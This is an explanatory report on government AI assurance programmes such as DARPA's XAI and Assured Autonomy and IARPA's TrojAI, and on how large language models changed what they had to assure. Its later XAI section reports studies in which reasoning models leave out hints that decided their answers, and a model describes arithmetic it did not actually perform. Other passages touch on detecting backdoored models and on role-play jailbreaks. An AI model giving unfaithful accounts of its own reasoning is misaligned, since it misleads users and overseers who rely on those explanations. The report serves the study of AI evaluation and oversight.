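# Government AI assurance programmes and the shift to foundation models

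## What the programmes were built to assure and how AI changed

Government AI assurance programmes fund research into ways of producing evidence that an AI system will behave acceptably in its intended use. Several governments planned multi-year programmes of this kind between about 2016 and 2019. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, planned four. Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) was to produce systems that could give users reasons for their decisions. Assured Autonomy covered the safety of machines that contain learned parts. Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) covered defences against deliberately altered inputs, and SAIL-ON covered systems that meet unexpected changes in their surroundings. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), DARPA's counterpart for the US intelligence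 agencies, planned Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI), which covered ways to find hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted in a model. Germany, France and Japan also had programmes.

The planners mostly had image classifiers and small simulated agents in mind. Large language models (LLMs), which generate text and often code or actions from a prompt, arrived while many of the programmes were running and changed what needed assuring.

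### How a fixed-term programme works

A programme at DARPA or IARPA starts with a programme manager, usually a scientist or engineer on a limited appointment. According to the Computing Research Association's *Serving as a DARPA PM* (2021), a new manager's first aim is to start their own programme as fast as possible. DARPA has about 100 managers and roughly 250 programmes at any one time, and the programmes by design last three to five years on average, according to its *Our Research*. Its managers typically stay for less than five years, according to DARPA's *Program Managers*. IARPA's *A Day in the Life of a PM* gives three to five years as both a manager's term and the length of a typical programme.

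A programme that starts late or runs long can therefore still be running after the person who wrote its goals has left. Jeff Alstott managed TrojAI when the U.S. Army Research Office issued its *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019). Kristopher Reese was manager by the time *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gave the final account of the programme.

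The agency publishes the manager's plan in a broad agency announcement (BAA), which sets out goals, phases and measures and invites proposals. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), a typical BAA, divides 48 months into phases of 12, 18 and 18 months, with two reviews a year and the main evaluation near the end of each phase. It also sets milestones for the phases, which are results the programme is to reach by a stated phase or date. DARPA kept the right to pay for the work in increments, with options at the end of a phase. An option is a further period of work that the agency may buy but has not promised to. TrojAI had one base year and one option year, and funding for the second year depended on satisfactory performance and available money.

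The teams that win awards are called performers. For XAI, Gunning expected eight to twelve development teams at $800,000 to $2 million a year each (*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, 2016). A separate test and evaluation team sets the tests and scores the results. In GARD, no organisation could both develop defences and build the testbed, and a government evaluator ran the evaluations. In TrojAI, the testers used their own machines to run the performers' software on models the performers had never seen. Jason Matheny, then IARPA's director, said that a quarter of the agency's budget went on this kind of testing, according to Government Executive's *Intel Community Scientist Subjects Contracts to Frequent Review* (2017).

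An agency can change a programme's goals at several points. Before work begins, it can circulate a draft and amend the final announcement. IARPA took comments on a TrojAI draft that, FedScoop reported, already mentioned possible follow-on work after the option year. Goals can also change in contract talks. DARPA said in the GARD announcement that it would negotiate changes to the statement of work, the contract's list of tasks, if researchers elsewhere had not published enough attacks to test against.

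Once work is under way, an agency has more room to change the design of the tests than other parts of the programme. XAI's developers chose their own test problems in the first phase, while the evaluator worked out common ones for the second. IARPA left the exact settings of each TrojAI stage to be fixed as the performers' abilities became clear. An agency can also decline an option at the end of a phase, and it can extend the work or start something new when the programme ends.

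The Computing Research Association credits DARPA's lean, bottom-up structure with letting it change focus quickly as new problems become important. That applies mostly to the agency as a whole, which can start a new programme whenever a manager makes the case for one, while a programme already under contract has less freedom to change.

### Classifiers, simulated agents and language models

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. It receives the picture as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. A neural network, a long chain of simple calculations with adjustable numbers called parameters, turns the grid into one score per label, and the classifier picks the label with the highest score. During training, the developer feeds in many pictures with known labels and adjusts the parameters so that the right label scores higher. TrojAI's planners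 used German traffic sign recognition as their reference case, and their first models were to have only five labels.

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually comes to favour the actions that earned more. XAI's version was a simulated drone flying missions. LavaWorld, which TrojAI's testers used in 2023, is simpler and shows the whole mechanism. The agent starts in one corner of a grid and has to reach a green square in the opposite corner without entering lava. At each step its input is only the 7-by-7 block of squares in front of it. If it reaches the goal at step t, out of a maximum of T steps, it earns

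reward = 1 − 0.9 × t/T,

and otherwise it earns nothing. An agent that arrives halfway through its allotted time gets 0.55. These are tiny systems: the figures that Reese and colleagues give for the 714 LavaWorld networks work out at about a third of a megabyte each.

A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many tasks. LLMs are the main example. In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a large part of the text on the internet. In later stages, called fine-tuning, the developer uses smaller, selected data to turn this predictor into a helpful assistant. The model produces free text rather than choosing from a list of labels. Developers can also connect it to tools such as email or a web browser and let it work through many steps. The resulting system is called an agent,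 as is a policy for crossing a grid, but the two have little in common.

### Four assumptions behind the measurements

Classifiers and simulated agents suited programmes with dated milestones because testers could quantify failure without great expense. This relied on four assumptions. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who specialise in attacks on machine learning, compare older models with LLMs on each assumption and conclude that security research has become harder to define, carry out and evaluate. Theirs is a position paper based on case studies, with no new experiments.

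**Errors could be counted against a right answer.** Every test picture had a label, so two laboratories testing the same network on the same pictures would count the same number of mismatches. For the grid-world agent, testers could use the reward as the measure. If a tester asks a language model how to build a bomb and gets a page of text back, whether the safeguards failed depends on whether the page would help anyone build one, and Rando and colleagues point out that people without expertise struggle to tell. Testers often use a second language model as judge, but many such judges count any reply short of a refusal as a success for the attacker, even a harmless one. Some failures can still be checked directly when a model works as an agent. For example, an attacker may want it to send an unauthorised email, and a tester can check whether the email went out.

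**Changes to the input could be bounded.** An adversarial attack on a classifier is a deliberate change to the picture that makes the network answer wrongly. Write x for the original picture, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and x′ for the altered one. A common rule admits only alterations for which

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ 8/255 for every pixel value i.

No pixel value may change by more than 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The altered picture looks much the same to a person, so its correct label stays the same. Robust accuracy can therefore be defined exactly as the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly under every permitted alteration. Testers could estimate it by having a computer search for the worst alteration.

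This bound was always a simplification. In 2019, the GARD planners at DARPA warned that the leading defence protected only against changes of the size and type it was trained for, and they wanted tests with physical alterations such as stickers on street signs. The bound has no obvious counterpart for a language model. Someone can get forbidden instructions by asking the model to play a character in a story, which is not a small change to some original prompt. The model should not give those instructions in response to any prompt, so any text is a potential attack.

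Rando and colleagues themselves set out a reasonable reply to this. Researchers could invent bounded problems for language models, such as attacks limited to a prefix of fixed length, but they have mostly preferred to study realistic attackers. On this view, the old problem was easier to measure because it was artificial. Even so, the bounded problem for images remains largely unsolved after a decade of work.

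**Testers could train hundreds of models cheaply.** This mattered most for TrojAI, where a detector judges each model clean or tampered with, so each model gives only one result. The plan for the first stage was 1,000 public models and 100 hidden ones, and the testers delivered roughly that in June 2020, with 1,200 image classifiers averaging about 0.1 gigabytes each. Their first round on language models, in April 2024, had only 24 models, at nearly 13 gigabytes each, and only 12 were for testing. If a detector is right with probability p, its measured accuracy on n models has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At p = 0.8, that is 4 percentage points with 100 models and almost 12 points with 12 models, which is too imprecise to distinguish a good detector from a fairly good one. The testers also could not have trained the language models from scratch, because one training run for an LLM can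 cost millions of dollars.

**Each model had one task.** A traffic-sign classifier is useful if it classifies traffic signs accurately, so a tester can immediately see how much a defence reduces that accuracy. A developer who wants to remove a language model's knowledge of bioweapons also wants to keep its knowledge of virology and everything else that people use it for, and no fixed test set covers all of that. Testers still have to measure usefulness, because a model that refuses every request would pass any test of safety alone.

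### The models and the programmes, 2016–2026

The planners already knew about language models. OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs, in February 2019. DARPA published the GARD announcement the same month, and IARPA held its TrojAI briefing for prospective bidders on the 26th. The models grew larger and gained a wider range of uses only later.

The table lists the main releases beside the US programmes, using Reese and colleagues' dates for the releases. For 2023 it also draws on *Algorithmic Robustness* (Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues, 2023), which in October of that year described XAI in the past tense and GARD and SAIL-ON in the present. The entry for 2025 is *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), DARPA's announcement of a programme it designed after language models had arrived.

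| Year | Models | Programmes |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | | DARPA briefs bidders on XAI (August) |
| 2017 | Google researchers introduce the transformer, the network design behind LLMs | XAI begins; DARPA announces Assured Autonomy |
| 2018 | Google releases BERT, a model for language tasks (October) | |
| 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters (February) | DARPA announces GARD (February) and SAIL-ON; IARPA announces TrojAI (May); planned start of GARD (December) |
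| 2020 | OpenAI releases GPT-3 (June) | TrojAI begins |
| 2021 | | XAI ends |
| 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT (November) | IARPA extends TrojAI |
| 2023 | Meta releases the first LLaMA weights (February); OpenAI releases GPT-4 (March) | GARD and SAIL-ON still current in October; GARD's planned 48 months run out (end of November) |
| 2024 | OpenAI releases its o1 reasoning models | TrojAI's first LLM round (April) and last new round (December) |
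| 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1, an open-weight reasoning model | DARPA announces SABER (March) |
| 2026 | Language models work as agents, with tools and over many steps | IARPA's final report on TrojAI (January) |

TrojAI first tested a large language model almost four years after GPT-3 was released. Part of the delay was due to lack of access. A method that inspects a model's parameters needs an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, and OpenAI did not publish those of GPT-3. Reese and colleagues say the LLaMA release let them begin. Access cannot explain all of the delay, since smaller text generators with public weights, such as GPT-2, were available earlier, and the first test round came 14 months after LLaMA.

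### Four outcomes and the documents that would show them

A goal written before language models arrived could have one of four outcomes. It was **rewritten** if the agency changed the goal itself to cover the new models. The clearest evidence would be an amended announcement, and agencies mark their amendments. For example, DARPA's *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026) is labelled Amendment 01 and has every change highlighted. But those changes concern a cybersecurity certification, so an amendment alone doesn't show that a research goal changed.

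Budget papers are a second place to look for a change of aim. The summary of changes in DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018) shows, for example, the 2017 figure for information and communications technology dropping from $353.6 million to $341.9 million. That total covers many programmes, so a change in one programme's aim would show up, if anywhere, in that programme's yearly description. Changes to contracts would be better evidence than budget totals or programme descriptions, but agencies seldom publish them, and some rewriting may have left no public record.

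A goal was **supplemented** if the agency kept it and added separate work for the new models. An extension, a new series of tests or a new programme such as SABER would be evidence of this, provided the old measure stayed in force.

**Narrowed** describes a goal that the agency stated broadly but pursued only on older kinds of model. Agencies don't announce this narrowing, so identifying it requires comparing the announced scope with the data used in the evaluations. GARD is an obvious programme to check, because DARPA wrote of defending machine learning in general but made images compulsory and text optional.

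A goal **expired** if it ended unchanged. The evidence would be a final report or last evaluation that still uses the original measures on the original kinds of system, with no amendment or added work. One programme can show several of these outcomes, since most had more than one goal.

XAI ended in 2021 as scheduled, which by itself doesn't show whether it succeeded or failed. DARPA routinely moves resources to other priorities when a programme concludes. Failure also carries less stigma there than in most of government. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* describes a culture of risk-taking in which the agency tolerates failure. Judging whether a programme failed on its own terms requires comparing its last measured results with the targets in its announcement, on the systems for which the agency set them. A programme can meet those targets even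 if the systems no longer matter by the time it ends.

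## DARPA's Explainable AI programme, 2017–2021

The XAI programme ended before ChatGPT was released. While it ran, explaining an AI system still mostly meant explaining a label or a single action by an agent.

### The goals of 2016

In the August 2016 announcement, Gunning set three research problems. Developers were to create machine learning methods that produced understandable models while keeping predictive accuracy high, and to build explanation interfaces, the screens and dialogues that present explanations to users. A separate team was to summarise psychological theories of explanation and turn them into a computational model for predicting how well a given explanation would work.

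The programme set the condition about accuracy because Gunning saw a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Deep neural networks were often the most accurate models and the hardest to explain. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of readable tests, were easy to explain but less accurate. He suggested three ways to address this: changing neural networks so that they learn features people can name, using more structured models from the start, or treating a finished model as a black box and inferring a simpler one from its inputs and outputs.

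DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) describes the intended user as an expert in the subject, such as an intelligence analyst, but not in machine learning. An explanation had to make the machine's reasons understandable to this person, but did not have to persuade them that the machine was right.

The psychology team had to deliver a written summary after 12 months and a computational model after 24, and the developers had to deliver software toolkits at the end. The milestones had no pass marks, and Gunning gave no figure for accuracy or for how much an explanation should help. He listed what to measure: the user's satisfaction, their understanding of how the system works (their "mental model"), their task performance, and whether they trusted the system when they should. Being able to correct the system counted as extra credit.

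The programme had two challenge areas. In data analysis, a system picked out events in video, images and text, and an analyst decided which ones to pursue. In autonomy, a simulated drone or similar agent was trained by reinforcement learning, and an operator decided which missions to give it. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) lists five teams working on data analysis, three on autonomy and three on both. The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator.

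### How a heatmap explains a classification

SRI International, one of the data analysis teams, built a system that answers questions about pictures. Given a photograph and the question "What kind of truck is this?", it chooses among 3,129 possible answers, so it is still a classifier. Its explanation is a heatmap, a copy of the picture with bright colours over the regions that most influenced the answer.

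SRI made its heatmaps from numbers inside the network. A simpler method, RISE, needs no access to the inside at all. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced it, and Saenko belonged to the XAI team led by Berkeley. It works as follows:

1. The computer draws a random mask, a coarse grid of (say) 8 by 8 squares, each either visible or hidden, and stretches it smoothly to the size of the picture.
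2. It darkens the hidden parts and gives the result to the classifier.
3. It records the probability that the classifier assigns to the label in question, such as "cat".
4. It repeats this with thousands of masks and gives each pixel its average probability over the masks that left it visible.

For a pixel p, this comes to

S(p) = (1 / qN) × Σᵢ f(x ⊙ Mᵢ) × Mᵢ(p),

where x is the picture, Mᵢ is the i-th of N masks, ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel, f is the classifier's probability for the label, and q is the average visibility of a pixel. Suppose that each square is visible half the time, and that the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 whenever the cat's face is visible and 0.1 otherwise. Pixels in the face then score 0.9. A pixel in the background scores 0.5, because the face is visible in only half of the masks that leave that pixel visible. The face comes out bright.

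*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju et al., 2016) traced a label's score back through the network's internal calculations to produce a separate heatmap for each label. For a question about the colour of a fire hydrant, the map for "red" covered the hydrant's red lower part, and the map for "yellow" covered its yellow cap. Such a map shows where the evidence is in the image, but not how the network interpreted it. When SRI's system mislabelled a dump truck as a pickup, for example, the heatmap was correctly on the truck.

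Researchers still use these methods on the kind of model they were designed for. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies RISE, with 4,000 masks per image, as a neutral check on other methods for explaining image classifiers.

### How Oregon State explained an agent's decisions

Oregon State University's team, working on autonomy, built a small strategy game. At each decision the agent must attack an object in one of four quadrants of a map. For each possible action a in situation s, it estimates the total future reward, written Q(s, a), and takes the action with the highest estimate. One total per action gives a user no idea of the reasons, so the team trained a separate network for each of six kinds of reward, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one. The total is their sum:

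Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a).

The user sees these parts as bars, which add up to exactly the quantity that the agent compares. In an invented example, attacking quadrant 1 has a bar of +100 for destroying an enemy fort and one of −60 for damaging a friendly fort, while attacking quadrant 2 has bars of +50 and −5. The totals are 40 and 45, so the agent attacks quadrant 2, and the user can see that the risk to the friendly fort decided the choice. The team also made heatmaps for each bar by altering an object, for example turning a friend into an enemy, and measuring how much the bar changed.

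Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested both kinds of explanation on 124 people with no training in AI. One group saw heatmaps, one saw reward bars, one saw both and one saw neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's target and then saw what it did, along with any explanation their group received. At the end, they described in writing how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

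People who saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). Neither explanation alone produced a significant improvement over no explanation. The bars also showed that the agent's estimates wrongly included penalties for hitting friendly units even when it was attacking enemies, a leftover from random moves during training. Eight participants noticed this error, and all eight had seen the bars.

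How well participants predicted depended heavily on the decision, and no group improved during the session. At three of the decisions, people with both explanations predicted worst and people with none predicted best. Some of those with both had tried to take account of everything on the screen, and their group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

### What improved for users

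About 12,700 people took part in XAI's user studies, according to *Explainable AI (XAI)*, the July 2021 slides by Turek, who had taken over from Gunning as programme manager in 2019. About 1,900 were guided by a researcher, and the rest worked alone, for instance through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The evaluator's template compared the same system with full, partial and no explanations, and added a conventional system as a baseline. This let a team separate the effect of the explanation from that of a better or worse model.

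Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. This is weak evidence of success, because DARPA wanted appropriate trust, and people may like an explanation that misleads them. *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (Ray, Cogswell and colleagues, 2021) reports a result close to this from SRI. Online workers judged whether the picture system would answer a question correctly, with a bonus for accuracy, and guessing would give about 50%.

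| What the workers saw | All cases | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.2% | 64.0% | 49.3% |
| Ordinary heatmap | 56.9% | 63.2% | 49.6% |
| Heatmap selected for helpfulness, plus error map | 60.0% | 59.5% | 60.4% |
| Heatmap trained on human attention, plus error map | 60.1% | 65.2% | 55.1% |

The ordinary heatmap did not help. Workers expected a correct answer when the bright area covered the relevant object, but it covered relevant objects almost equally well whether the system was right or wrong. The error maps, which came from a second network the team had trained to predict when the system would fail, helped a little. Ray and colleagues report a 30% improvement, but their table shows about three percentage points. With the selected heatmap, workers caught more wrong answers but also doubted more right ones, so part of that gain may come from general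 wariness. Each group gave between 2,250 and 3,960 ratings, but five workers rated each item, so the ratings aren't independent and the three-point improvement is less certain than those totals suggest.

*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) found that explanations did not improve people's predictions of a visual question answering model's behaviour once they had practised with immediate feedback on their guesses. A small network given only the model's output scores could predict its failures with 81% accuracy, which suggests that showing users the model's confidence might have helped them more than a heatmap.

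Other results were more encouraging. Rutgers University and GE Healthcare showed radiologists example scans chosen to teach them how an algorithm detected a collapsed lung. Turek reports that the radiologists could predict the algorithm's output better than they could predict the condition. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) showed 31 students a game-playing agent that had learned to rely on hint pixels in the picture. About two-thirds thought it was following the ball when they watched without heatmaps, and about two-thirds recognised that it was using the hints when they watched with heatmaps. The same students watched the same videos twice, so practice may explain some of this large change.

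Hamid, Dodge and colleagues later warned that traditional ways of scoring people's predictions can mislead, and tried an alternative with 69 participants. Some of the programme's disappointing results on prediction may therefore be due to the scoring, though it is hard to say how many.

**Task performance.** Turek concluded that explanations improve people's work only when the task is hard enough that they need help. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual, but the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Carnegie Mellon University had one practical success, a tool that let a person find tampered image classifiers better than the automated detectors of September 2020 could alone.

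Making a model explainable did not always reduce its accuracy. Guided Zoom, a Berkeley method, checks whether the evidence behind a classification resembles the evidence the network used in training, and can then correct the answer. It raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on bird species, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dog breeds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. These gains are small and come from sets of very similar classes, where focusing on the right detail matters most.

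### The managers' verdict

In *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (2021), Gunning, Vorm and colleagues reviewed the work as it ended. They thought the programme had stimulated research well beyond its own teams, and they cited evidence that training a system to produce explanations can make it more accurate. They had also gathered the teams' code and papers in a public toolkit. They concluded that no single kind of explanation suits everyone, and that the problem of measuring whether an explanation works was still unsolved.

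The computational model of explanation was judged "a bridge too far", so the psychology team produced a descriptive model instead. It described how an explanation changes a user's understanding and, through that, their performance and trust. The model helped the other teams design their studies, but it could not predict which explanations would work.

The programme also dropped the common test problems for the second phase. The managers decided they would learn more from a wide range of problems, and the evaluator developed a system for scoring the quality of each team's user study. This was a sensible way to get better experiments, but it meant the programme could not show which of its eleven approaches explained best, which had been the purpose of the "Comparative Evaluations" phase.

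The retrospective does not mention large language models, although its journal accepted it on 30 November 2021, 17 months after OpenAI released GPT-3. The managers expected new AI techniques to need explaining but named none. They wrote that the "AI apocalypse" of earlier headlines had faded to "a distant curiosity". In May 2022 the U.S. Department of Defense's *XAI* (2022) still gave the original aim of developing a range of methods that balance accuracy against explainability.

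XAI's goals therefore stayed the same until the programme ended, and it partly met them. The teams delivered the methods and interfaces, and some of the methods did not reduce accuracy. Users benefited only in some tasks, and the psychology team missed its main technical milestone. A more precise verdict is impossible because DARPA never said how large a benefit would count as success.

### From one label to a long answer

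A heatmap for an image classifier explains the probability of one label. A language model produces a probability for every token it writes, and each depends on the prompt and all the tokens before it. For a prompt of 200 tokens and an answer of 300, applying the masking method to each token of the answer would give 300 heatmaps with a total of 104,850 values. A user could not read that many, and the Oregon State participants had already struggled with a few maps and bars.

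Adding up the log-probabilities of all the tokens makes it possible to produce one heatmap for the whole answer, but that heatmap explains why the model produced this exact wording. The user presumably wants to know why the model gave the advice, and the same advice in other words would have a different heatmap. Masking also changes the meaning of text more than that of pictures. A photograph with a dark patch still shows the same scene, while removing the word "not" from a sentence changes the request.

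Reward bars don't transfer easily to language models either. They worked because Oregon State built the agent out of six separate value estimates before training it. A language model trained to predict text has no such parts to display.

A language model can, however, explain itself in ordinary sentences and answer follow-up questions, which XAI's developers worked hard to achieve. But its explanation may not be faithful, meaning that it may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. Ray and colleagues had already distinguished faithfulness from helpfulness. They constructed a fake heatmap that was centred when their second network predicted a correct answer and random when it predicted a mistake. The fake heatmap scored 14.5 on their automatic measure of helpfulness, against 4.9 for the best single map they had proposed, even though it showed nothing of how the system worked.

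Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether models that write out their reasoning before answering do so faithfully, disclosing what influenced the answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The models could often answer such questions without written reasoning, so omissions may be less common on problems they can solve only by reasoning in writing. The result is still awkward for users who rely on a system's explanations, as in XAI, because the written reasoning looked complete even though it left out the hint that had decided the answer.

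*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) directly compared a model's explanation of its answer with the computation that produced it. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The researchers instead found one pathway that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit. Their technique replaces parts of the model with more interpretable components, then alters those components to check their effect. It is closer to XAI's "deep explanation" than to a heatmap, and it requires expert labour. The researchers said it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

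## DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme

In August 2017, during XAI's first year, DARPA announced Assured Autonomy, a programme intended to guarantee the safety of vehicles and other machines that contain machine-learned components. This was a more demanding aim than that of XAI's developers, who tried to help people judge whether an AI system was right.

### The goal and the measures of 2017

Engineers usually show that a machine is safe by following strict standards during design and then testing the result. In its launch statement, DARPA (2017) argued that this approach does not extend to systems that learn, because the standards assume a human operator and a machine that stays the same after delivery. Testing alone would take too long. In a briefing to bidders, programme manager Sandeep Neema (2017, *Assured Autonomy*) cited a RAND Corporation estimate that testing self-driving cars would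 require 11 billion miles of driving, 500 years and $6 billion.

The programme aimed for "continual assurance". In this approach, described on DARPA's web page *Assured Autonomy*, developers give provisional assurance of safety and correct functioning at design time, then monitor and update it while the machine operates. The programme gave priority to vehicles from the start, and covered machines with learning-enabled components, which are parts whose behaviour is learned, such as a neural network trained to find a runway in camera images. DARPA deliberately defined these components broadly to include classifiers, controllers trained by reinforcement learning and learned models of how a vehicle moves.

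Neema set out four measures, with figures for each phase:

| Measure | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of system that design-time methods can handle | 20 dimensions, 1–2 learned components | 40 dimensions, 2–4 components | 100 dimensions, 4–6 components |
| Extra computing load from monitoring | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Pieces of conditional evidence in the assurance case | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
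| Physical trials needed, compared with 10,000–100,000 in 2017 | one tenth | one hundredth | one thousandth |

A dimension is one of the numbers that describe the system's state, such as its speed or heading. Neema called the figures illustrative and asked bidders to propose measures suited to their own methods, so the figures were less binding than ordinary milestones.

DARPA planned three phases of 18, 15 and 15 months, from May 2018 to April 2022. The first phase appears to have gone to plan, since DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reported in January of that year that an 18-month first phase had recently ended. DARPA still called the programme ongoing in June 2022, so it ran past its planned end, though the exact finishing date is unclear. In a budget request, DARPA (2019) put the programme's cost at $15.7 million for the 2018 fiscal year and $17.5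 million for 2019, and asked for $25.6 million for 2020.

### Proof, monitors and an assurance case

The programme linked three methods, one of which was formal verification. This is a mathematical proof that a system meets a stated requirement for every input in a stated range, whereas a test covers only the inputs that someone tried. For learned components, such a proof usually depends on a condition. For instance, a developer might prove that an aircraft stays on the taxiway as long as its camera network's estimate of its position is never off by more than a metre. Neema called this kind of result conditional evidence.

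A runtime monitor is software that checks such conditions while the machine operates. It might compare each new camera image with the training images and raise an alarm if it differs too much from them. A simpler safety routine can then take over and, for example, stop the vehicle.

An assurance case is an argument that connects evidence to a conclusion. The main claim, such as "this aircraft taxis safely", is supported by smaller claims, each of which depends on a proof, a test result or a monitor. Engineers already wrote these cases for conventional machines, and a German programme worked on one for pedestrian detection. DARPA wanted a dynamic version that software would re-evaluate during operation. If the camera monitor raised an alarm, every claim that relied on the camera would lose support, and the vehicle could respond at once.

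### Keeping an aircraft on the taxiway

Boeing provided an experimental system for taxiing, which several teams used. Its camera network, TaxiNet, has 24 layers, according to *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023). It takes a picture of the taxiway and returns two numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres, p, and its angle to the line in degrees, θ. A controller turns these into a steering angle. *SAVER* (2024), a later study of the same problem, gives the rule as

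φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

An aircraft that is 5 metres off the line and pointing 10 degrees away from it gets a command of −3.7 − 4.4 = −8.1, which turns it back. If the network's distance estimate is off by a metre, the command changes by 0.74. The aircraft moves, the camera takes another picture and the loop repeats, so the whole system's safety depends on a long series of estimates.

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes how a team from Berkeley used a toolkit called VerifAI to look for failures at design time. The team described runway scenarios in a special programming language and ran them in a flight simulator. They sorted the failures by cause and used them to retrain the neural network, which eliminated several kinds of failure and improved its overall performance. This kind of search cannot prove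 that no faults remain.

The Phase 1 demonstration also used a small test aircraft. When an obstacle appeared, the monitoring software detected it and the aircraft steered around it. When the researchers obscured the camera or added noise to its images, the aircraft stopped until it could safely continue. Collins Aerospace, which worked with Stanford University and others, demonstrated monitors that stepped in when a learned component had a simulated defect. DARPA's account gives no number of trials, detection rate or false alarm rate, so the demonstration showed that the parts could work together, but not how reliably. The same is true of the other platforms, a military land vehicle and an undersea vehicle, although the land vehicle's team had computer-checked proofs for its learned components.

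*SAVER* gives a more exact result from a test in which a Cessna taxied 100 metres at 5 metres per second from the starting position in the example above. With random noise on every pixel, the aircraft's likelihood of getting within 1 metre of the centreline was below the required 90%.

Proving a property of TaxiNet, rather than testing it on samples, requires a description of every picture the camera might take. In 2022, Katz and colleagues approached this by training a second network to generate taxiway pictures from four numbers: the aircraft's distance, its angle, and two numbers for other variation in the scene. They joined the two networks so that a verifier could consider every combination of the four numbers. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists the simplifications this took. The researchers reduced the original pictures from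 200 by 360 pixels in colour, or 216,000 numbers each, to 8 by 16 in greyscale, or 128 numbers. They also replaced the picture generator with a smaller network that imitates it. The resulting proof covers only pictures that the smaller network can generate, so if a real puddle or shadow looks different from all of them, safety depends on the monitor.

### Putting bounds on a small network

Many networks are built from a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Two of them are enough to show how verification works:

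y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), with x between 0 and 1.

Suppose the machine is safe as long as y stays below 0.6. The simplest method, interval analysis, finds a range for each part and combines the ranges. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5, so the method calculates that their difference lies between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 1 − 0 = 1. It cannot prove the machine is safe, because 1 is above 0.6.

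In fact the network is safe. If x is at most 0.5, the second term is zero and y = x. If x is larger, y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. So the true range is 0 to 0.5. Interval analysis went wrong because it treated the two terms as independent. For y to reach 1, x would have to be 1 in the first term and at most 0.5 in the second.

A better method keeps track of x by enclosing the second term between two straight lines:

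x − 0.5 ≤ ReLU(x − 0.5) ≤ 0.5x.

This gives y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5 and y ≥ x − 0.5x = 0.5x, which is never negative, so the bounds on y are 0 and 0.5, its exact range. In a deep network, the gaps between the lines add up from layer to layer and the bounds become loose again. The verifier then has to split the problem into cases, as in the previous paragraph, with each ReLU either on or off.

Exact analysis takes so much computation because there are so many cases. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise drones on how to turn to avoid a collision, have 300 ReLUs each, so each has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers avoid most of this work by ignoring ReLUs that cannot switch within the given input range and by discarding whole groups of cases as soon as the bounds settle them.

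No known verification method is fast on every network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes test networks, each built from a logic puzzle so that the network's output can reach a certain value only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would solve all such puzzles quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

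### What verifiers can handle in 2026

For each question in this annual competition, a tool tries either to prove a property of a network or to find an input that violates it. For the networks below, the time limits averaged between half a minute and 20 minutes per question. The last column is for the overall winner, α,β-CROWN.

| Network | Parameters | Questions | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone stability controller | 275 | 80 | 100% |
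| ACAS Xu | 13,000 each | 186 | 100% |
| Aircraft taxiing, with picture generator | 203,000 | 60 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |
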